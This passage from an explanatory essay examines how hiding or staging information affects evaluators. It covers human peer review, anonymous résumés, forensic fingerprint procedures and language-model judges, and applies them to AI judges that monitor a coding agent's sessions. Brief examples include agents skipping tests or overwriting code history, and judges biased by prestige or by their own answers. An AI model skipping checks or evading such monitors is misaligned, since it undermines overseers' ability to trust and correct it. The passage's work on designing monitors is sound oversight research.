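At ICLR, the prestige gap that Ibrahim and colleagues measured occurred almost entirely among papers with a preprint. The acceptance rate for borderline papers from outside the top institutions was 3.4 percentage points lower than for those from top institutions when a preprint was available before the decision, but only 0.2 points lower when none was. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in the scores of more than 18,000 papers submitted for the 2026 conference. The study ranked institutions in ten tiers by prestige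 and averaged the tiers of each paper's authors. Each one-tier increase in average prestige was associated with a score 0.071 points higher for papers with an early preprint and 0.050 points higher for papers without one.

About 70% of the link between prestige and scores was present even without a preprint. Prestigious institutions may produce better papers, or reviewers may have had other ways to identify them. The link was steeper for papers with a preprint, but the difference adds at most 0.19 points across the whole prestige scale, and it can't be distinguished from noise if a paper's prestige depends on its first author alone. Authors also choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in ways that neither team could measure. The two results suggest, but can't establish, that blinding works better when it actually hides the authors.

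### What anonymity can't fix, and what it can break

Anonymous work can still carry traces of who produced it. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray studied anonymous research proposals to the Gates Foundation and found that women received lower scores than men. The difference was associated with wording. Women tended to use narrower, more specific terms than men, and reviewers preferred broader ones. Hiding names can't remove a preference like that, just as it leaves most of an AI judge's preference for its own work in place.

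Changes over time can also look like effects of blinding. The journal Behavioral Ecology published more papers with female first authors after it adopted double-blind review in 2001, but critics pointed out that similar journals that hadn't adopted it saw the same rise.

Blinding can even hurt the people it is meant to help. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon describe a French experiment in which the public employment service offered to remove names and other identifying details from job applications. Firms that agreed to take part were randomly assigned to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Those given anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

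The researchers give two reasons. First, the firms had volunteered to take part and were already relatively favourable to minority candidates, so there was little prejudice for anonymity to remove. Second, employers who knew a candidate's background seem to have made allowances for it. A period of unemployment counts less against an applicant if the employer thinks discrimination may have caused it. When the name was hidden, employers still saw the unemployment but had no reason to make that allowance.

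The same thing could happen in a code review. Suppose the bookshop's patch contains a clumsy workaround that the agent used because the user had forbidden changes to the payments database. A judge that can't see the conversation still sees the workaround and marks it down as poor engineering. So before hiding context, a developer should check whether it explains something the judge will still see.

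### AI reviewers and famous names

Researchers repeated many of these experiments with language models as the reviewers, and most found that prestige raises scores. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave four models 330 economics papers with different names and affiliations attached. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a leading male economist than when they were anonymous. Gemma and LLaMA also favoured famous authors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't. All four rated papers higher when the authors appeared to work at MIT or Harvard. Invented names with no affiliation made no clear difference, so the higher scores came from reputation and not just from the presence of a name.

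Current models show the effect too. Zhao and colleagues had five models review 600 ICLR papers, first without an author and then with a short description of one, ranging from a less established researcher to a senior figure with over 100,000 citations. Four of the five models rated papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the highest-reputation author than with the lowest, and for Claude Opus 5 the difference was 0.5. These differences are larger than the one between papers with and without preprints in human reviewing, but the comparison isn't fair because the models were told the author's status explicitly, whereas a preprint only gives a human reviewer the chance to find out.

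A final score can hide much of the effect. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 ICLR papers with authors from eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. They recorded each model's whole-number rating and, for the open models, also calculated an expected rating, which is the average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The table shows how often each group of universities received the higher rating for the same accepted paper.

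| Model | Whole-number rating: higher-ranked / lower-ranked / tie | Expected rating: higher-ranked / lower-ranked / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% / 80.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 56.8% / 27.7% / 15.5% |

Because ratings are rounded to whole numbers, a small shift can change a paper's rating only if the paper is close to the boundary between two ratings. Another model, QwQ 32B, rejected 7.9% of the accepted papers when they came from a lower-ranked university and 3.2% when they came from a higher-ranked one.

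Unlike the judges in some earlier label experiments, these models sometimes mentioned the cue. One wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Others made allowances, as the French employers seem to have done, such as guessing that a paper from an obscure university was its author's first and rating it slightly more generously.

Howell, Wang and colleagues ran the largest test in *Prestige over merit* (2025), using 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini. They put 40 invented names and four universities on ten papers from the journal PNAS. When a paper carried a less prestigious university, the model scored it about 1% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer. Showing any name and university reduced the reviewer's recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 6.7%. Blinding an AI reviewer may change how strict it is as well as whom it favours,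 so a developer who removes names should recheck the pass mark.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found that affiliation had no effect on the scores AI reviewers gave. Two open models reviewed 165 ICLR papers with no affiliation, a prestigious one or an invented obscure one. Average scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, respectively, and those from Pixtral-Large were just as close together.

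But these models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Reading the text alone, they gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had scored 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. Scores this similar leave little room for a bias to show. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. The models found only 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt, and 22.2% when told to check claims against the results and figures.

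Alharbi's experiment is the only one of the five that tests whether hiding the author makes an AI reviewer more accurate, because it uses planted errors. It found no difference in accuracy. The other four show that reputation changes scores. Each compares identical papers, so the quality of the work can't explain the change, but these tests don't show how a model would do with real authors whose reputations carry some information.

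### What carries over to AI judges

In the experiments with people and with models, evaluators were influenced by a prestigious name when they could see it, and the effect mattered most near the pass mark. The size of the effect varied and seems to depend on the field, the evaluator and how prominently the name appears, so a developer can't apply a figure from WSDM or ICLR to an AI judge.

Measuring the effect directly is much easier with a model. A person who has seen a name can't forget it, so WSDM needed two groups of reviewers, and much of the difference between their scores came from ordinary disagreement. If one reviewer's score has a variance of 1 and two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.38, the difference between a blind score and an informed one has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.38) = 1.24. A developer can run the same model on the same patch in two fresh sessions, one with the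 name and one without. If repeated scores have a correlation of 0.95, the variance falls to 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.10, and the test needs about a twelfth as many pairs.

Easy repetition can be misleading, though. Howell and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of responses but used only ten papers, all of which a leading journal had already accepted. We would learn nothing about weaker papers, which are closer to being rejected, from more runs on these ten.

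Some of the problems of human blinding disappear with AI judges. AI judges don't choose which work to review, so the bidding effect at WSDM has no equivalent. Howell and colleagues point out that a developer can verify exactly what a model has read, which no conference can do with its reviewers. A judge with a search tool would lose this advantage, since it could find a preprint just as a person can.

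Even without a search tool, a model may know from its training who wrote a work. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers after the researchers had removed the names. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, but earlier drafts and press coverage had apparently been in that data. The researchers had to reword the titles and abstracts until the model no longer recognised them. A developer can run the same check by asking the judge, in a separate session, who wrote the work. Recognition is less of a concern for a patch an agent has just written than for well-known open-source code.

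Human reviewers and AI judges differ most in how much adding more of them helps. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that using four double-blind reviewers instead of one would raise the reliability of the WSDM scores, measured as a correlation, from 0.38 to 0.63. The estimate assumes that each reviewer contributes independent information. People with different training and tastes come closer to meeting that assumption than four copies of one model, which share their errors.

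Mixing models doesn't necessarily help. When Gloire and Mitra combined Qwen with a Llama model to guess authors, the pair did no better than Qwen alone, because the two made similar mistakes. All nine models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested favoured the higher-ranked universities. Averaging their scores would preserve that preference, so a developer who wants to remove it still has to take the affiliation out of the prompt.

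## Can a judge be shown more after a first verdict?

Staged disclosure means recording a judge's first verdict on limited information, then revealing more and recording any change. Reviewers in the WSDM experiment, by contrast, either saw the authors' names or didn't. In the bookshop, the software would save the judge's score for the second draft before showing it the note about the skipped test. The note could not have influenced that first score, and the judge could still take it into account afterward. Forensic scientists have worked out such procedures in detail because they need some of the information that biases them.

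### From the evidence to the suspect

After the Madrid train bombing, senior FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) recount in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that the examiners had compared Mayfield's print with the one from the scene without first studying each alone. An official review concluded that this probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which examiners find in a smudged print the features they have just seen in a clear one. The colleagues who checked the match also knew the first examiner's decision.

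A fingerprint examiner must see both prints to compare them, so the laboratory can control only when the examiner sees the suspect's print. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first marks the features of the print from the scene and records how certain each one is. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print, and the record must show every later change to the original markings.

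An earlier version of the procedure, from 2008, let examiners make any number of changes as long as they documented them. Dror and colleagues consider this too loose, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest that a laboratory could cap the share of markings an examiner may change, or let examiners add markings but not remove any. It could also use the recorded confidence, letting examiners freely revise tentative markings but requiring a blind review by someone else for any change to a confident one. If the first analysis contains many tentative markings, several examiners could study the print independently before any of them sees the suspect's.

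A 2021 extension by Dror and Jeff Kukucka covers other kinds of information and sets the order in which examiners receive them. Quigley-McBride and colleagues built a worksheet for it, for rating each item from 1 to 5 on how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation, and how irrelevant it is to the task. Examiners see items with low ratings first, and a laboratory may decide never to show them items above some cut-off. The table gives some of the suggested ratings and adds the nearest equivalents in the bookshop.

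| Forensic information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Bookshop equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 | The patch |
| Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 | Records of past sessions |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 | An automatic risk score |
| Another examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | An earlier judge's score |
| The suspect's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | The author's name |

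The database rankings are both useful and biasing, so two analysts work in stages. One runs the search and shuffles the candidates. The second compares them with the print from the scene, records a conclusion, and only then sees the rankings. If the second analyst changes the conclusion, they must record a reason.

The evidence that contextual bias exists is much stronger than the evidence that this remedy reduces it. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one FBI study, an examiner who made a false identification had substantially revised the first analysis after seeing the suspect's print. Quigley-McBride and colleagues write only that the remedy's central step, analysing the crime scene sample first, "may" reduce the bias. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*,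 reports that the FBI moved towards a linear approach partly in response to the Mayfield error, and the US Department of Justice describes its use by document examiners in Costa Rica. Adoption shows that laboratories can follow the procedure, but it doesn't show that their conclusions become more accurate.

Accuracy is hard to measure in real casework because the justice system seldom learns which convictions were wrong, as Dror points out. Some critics argue that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, whose mathematical model shows that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match. The model doesn't establish whether relevant information, which staged disclosure is meant to preserve, makes decisions more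 accurate.

### Locking the evidence before the verdict

Sometimes a judge never needs to see more after its first verdict. In *SGHA* (2026), five AI judges from different providers score research problems without knowing which method produced each one. They don't need that information to score a problem. Software matches the scores to the methods afterwards so the developer can compare the methods.

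Proof-Before-Preference, a procedure from *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), divides the judge's work into three turns. In the first turn, the judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting the passages that support each note. The software then locks the notes. In the second turn, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes. In the third, it adds up the scores and ranks the summaries.

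The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main tests, one language model wrote both summaries in each pair as paraphrases with the same meaning. Two people read 100 of the pairs and found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them respectively, so a good judge should usually declare a tie. The researchers then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older method. In the last column of the table, the judge first saw the labels the wrong way round and then corrected.

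| Procedure | Ties without labels | Ties with correct labels | Verdicts changed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 0% | 0% | 76–85% |
| Verdict guided by the four criteria | 71–84% | 8–22% | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 83–93% | 5–22% |

Frequent ties can't be the whole explanation, although a judge that calls nearly everything a tie has few verdicts to change. Judges that only considered the four criteria also declared many ties without labels, but most of those ties disappeared once the labels were shown, while the ties remained with locked notes. Considering the criteria alone also made judges more susceptible to padding in one of the summaries, much as Kapetanovic and colleagues found that analysing each criterion increased anchoring on one summary.

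Some of the results don't fit together, however. With immediate verdicts, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B chose the first summary 1,000 times out of 1,000 under the wrong labels, and again in a separate test under the correct labels. It is hard to see why correcting the labels would then change 76% and 82% of their verdicts. The paper's main text also describes these judges as barely affected by wrong labels, while its appendix describes a strong effect. The paper reports no confidence intervals.

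A low rate of change is also good only when the new information is worthless, as these labels were. If the software reveals that the bookshop's patch fails a test, the judge should change its verdict. The experiment doesn't show whether locked notes would make a judge ignore a failed test too, or whether a judge with locked notes still picks the better summary when one is better.

Proof-Before-Preference also hides nothing in the first turn. The published prompt gives the labels alongside the summaries, so the labels can influence the notes before the software locks them. A developer could have the notes written in a session without labels and reveal the labels later, which would be closer to the forensic procedure.

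### Answering before judging

A judge can also commit to an answer by solving the problem before it reads anyone else's solution. *J-Zero* (2026) comes close to this for mathematics by prompting the judge to "work it out yourself and check". But the judge already has both candidate answers in its context, so a persuasive mistake in either one can influence its calculation. To prevent this, a developer could give a fresh session only the question, save its answer, and then show that answer to the judge along with the candidate answers.

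The saved answer then serves as a reference. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends grading against a reference so that the judge relies less on how plausible an answer sounds. But a reference that the judge wrote itself is less reliable than one from a person or a test. If the judge solves 80% of the problems that the agent solves, and rejects every answer that differs from its own, it rejects 20% of the agent's correct answers. It also approves a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake, which is likely if the judge and the agent are the same model. When the two answers differ, it is therefore better for the judge to look more closely than to reject the agent's answer.

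This method suits problems with one right answer. But the bookshop's double charges can be fixed in several ways, and a judge that has just decided to disable the "Pay" button may mark down a server-side check because it differs from its own fix. In such cases, committing to an answer could strengthen the judge's preference for its own opinions, which Ansari and colleagues measured.

### What a second round adds

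A reviewer could also ask the author questions after a first review and then review the work again. Song (2026) tested this in *More Rounds, More Noise*, using the 30 pieces of work from Cross-Context Review, each with five planted errors. Every condition began with one review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, and three added a second review in another fresh session. The table gives averages per piece. A repeat is a finding that describes an error the review had already reported.

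| What the second reviewer had | Errors found | False alarms | Repeats | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| The work and the first reviewer's questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| The work, the questions and the author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| The work only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

For each piece, the second review found 0.34 to 0.43 new errors and added 3.2 to 4.5 false alarms, or roughly 9 to 12 false alarms per new error. Song attributes this to the first review finding the easy errors and the second inventing problems under pressure to report something new. In one run on a piece of code, the second reviewer reported seven new problems, but only one was real.

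The answers also distracted the reviewers. In a pilot, the prompt asked them to check whether the author's answers were correct, and some began reviewing the conversation instead of the work. In one case, three of the four new findings criticised the answers. Telling reviewers to use the answers only for reference lowered the pilot's false alarms slightly, from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece.

Song concludes that the best number of rounds is one. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the software only added the second reviewer's findings to the first's, which can't reduce false alarms whatever the second reviewer knows. When Song ran the single review three times and kept only findings that appeared in at least two runs, F1 rose to 0.393. The reviewers who saw only the work also reviewed independently, but they did worst, so the difference lies largely in how the software combined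 the findings, as with the pooled verdicts earlier.

In the second round, reviewers with the questions and answers had a higher F1 than those with only the work (0.303 against 0.263, p < 0.001), although the answers made no clear difference to reviewers who already had the questions. But the work-only condition had one run instead of three, and F1 here counts every repeat as a mistake. A reviewer who doesn't know what the first one found will report some of it again, and software could merge those repeats. With repeats excluded, F1 recalculated from the averages is 0.41 for a single review, 0.37 for a second review with the questions and answers, and 0.35 for a second review with only the work. The single review still does best, but its lead over both is roughly half as large.

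The study is also a weak test of staged disclosure, because the second stage revealed little. A new session of the model wrote the author's answers after reading only the work and the questions, so it had no information about the original request or how the work came about. Test results or records of earlier sessions would have given a second reviewer new evidence. Still, the results are a reason not to ask a judge for more findings without giving it more evidence.

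### Adding flags without withdrawing them

One limit that Dror and colleagues suggest is that an examiner may add to the first analysis but not delete from it. This rule is easy to apply to two AI judges. Suppose the bookshop has 50 bad agent sessions. In 30 of them the fault is visible in the session itself, and in the other 20 a judge can detect it only by comparing several sessions. A blind judge reads each session alone. A second judge also reads the history, which makes it slightly worse at spotting the visible faults.

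| | Visible alone (30) | Visible only across sessions (20) | All bad sessions (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Judge with history | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Flagged by either judge | 27–30 | 12 | 39–42 |

If the judge with history makes the final decision, the system catches 36 bad sessions and discards at least 3 correct flags from the blind judge. If the judge with history can add flags but not withdraw them, the system catches at least 39. The total reaches 42 if that judge catches all three visible faults that the blind judge missed.

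The rule also raises more false alarms. Suppose that of 1,000 harmless sessions, the blind judge flags 20 and the judge with history flags 30. Together they flag between 30 and 50, depending on the overlap. In the worst case, the system catches 3 more bad sessions than the judge with history alone and raises 20 more false alarms. Even then, the rule is worth using if a missed bad session does more harm than about seven false alarms.

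The judge with history doesn't need to see the blind verdict, since a program can combine the two verdicts. The two AI judges can therefore work separately, so that neither verdict anchors the other. This is an advantage over the forensic version, in which the same person makes both judgments and may defend the first. The program can also list the sessions that only the judge with history flagged, so that a person can check whether the history helps reveal real faults or mostly raises suspicion.

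A rule against withdrawing flags works badly when the information the first judge lacks would excuse the action. A blind judge may flag an agent for overwriting the code's shared history when the user had asked for that. If nobody can withdraw the flag, every such request produces a false alarm. The developer could give both judges the user's explicit permissions, or allow a withdrawal only when the software can identify the message that authorised the action. Letting the second judge overrule only tentative verdicts, as in the forensic procedure, is riskier with language models, because Xie and Alanwar found that a model can be almost certain of different verdicts in different contexts.

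### A test with shuffled and genuine history

A developer can add a third condition to the earlier test, in which a judge reviews the same cases with and without a piece of history. In the third condition, the developer shuffles the history between cases, so the judge sees history that looks normal but has nothing to do with the work.

Researchers have tested people in the same way, by giving them random information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. The experimenters had assigned the matches' criminal histories at random, but participants thought that whoever was said to have committed similar crimes looked more like the criminal.

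The comparison with shuffled history measures how far the judge's verdicts move when the history contains no information about the case. A shift in verdicts alone doesn't prove that the judge reasons badly, because a judge that doesn't know about the shuffling has good reason to take the notes seriously. The comparison with genuine history shows whether the notes are worth including, but not how much harm they do. Together, the two comparisons distinguish a judge that ignores history from one that history helps and harms equally.

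The earlier example of 1,000 patches shows why both are necessary. Suppose the judge again flags every patch that has a note about skipped tests. After shuffling, 14% of the faulty patches have a note, and so do 14% of the others.

| Condition | Missed faults | False alarms | Penalty if a miss counts as 20 | Penalty if a miss counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 20 | 40 | 440 | 140 |
| Shuffled notes | 17.2 | 160.4 | 504 | 246 |
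| Genuine notes | 10 | 126 | 326 | 176 |

A developer who ran only the shuffled test would delete the notes after seeing false alarms quadruple. That would be a mistake if a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, because the genuine notes lower the total penalty by a quarter, but it would be right if a missed fault is only 5 times as bad.

To test staged disclosure, the developer can add a condition in which the judge gives a blind verdict and then receives the genuine notes in the same session. If its final verdicts are no more accurate than those of a judge that saw everything at once, the extra stage isn't improving accuracy. Running this condition with shuffled notes as well would show whether the first verdict protects the judge from irrelevant information or makes it less likely to change its verdict whatever the notes contain.

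The agent that the judge oversees should produce the cases in the system where the judge will work, because fixed examples can hide self-attribution bias.

A small test can easily mislead, because only the cases where the verdict changes give the developer any information. Suppose genuine notes change 15 verdicts. If 12 of the changes are corrections and 3 are new errors, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If 10 are corrections and 5 are new errors, it would arise about 30% of the time. Faulty patches are rare in ordinary use, so the developer will probably need to add extra ones to the test and then recalculate the false alarms and misses for the real proportion of faulty patches.
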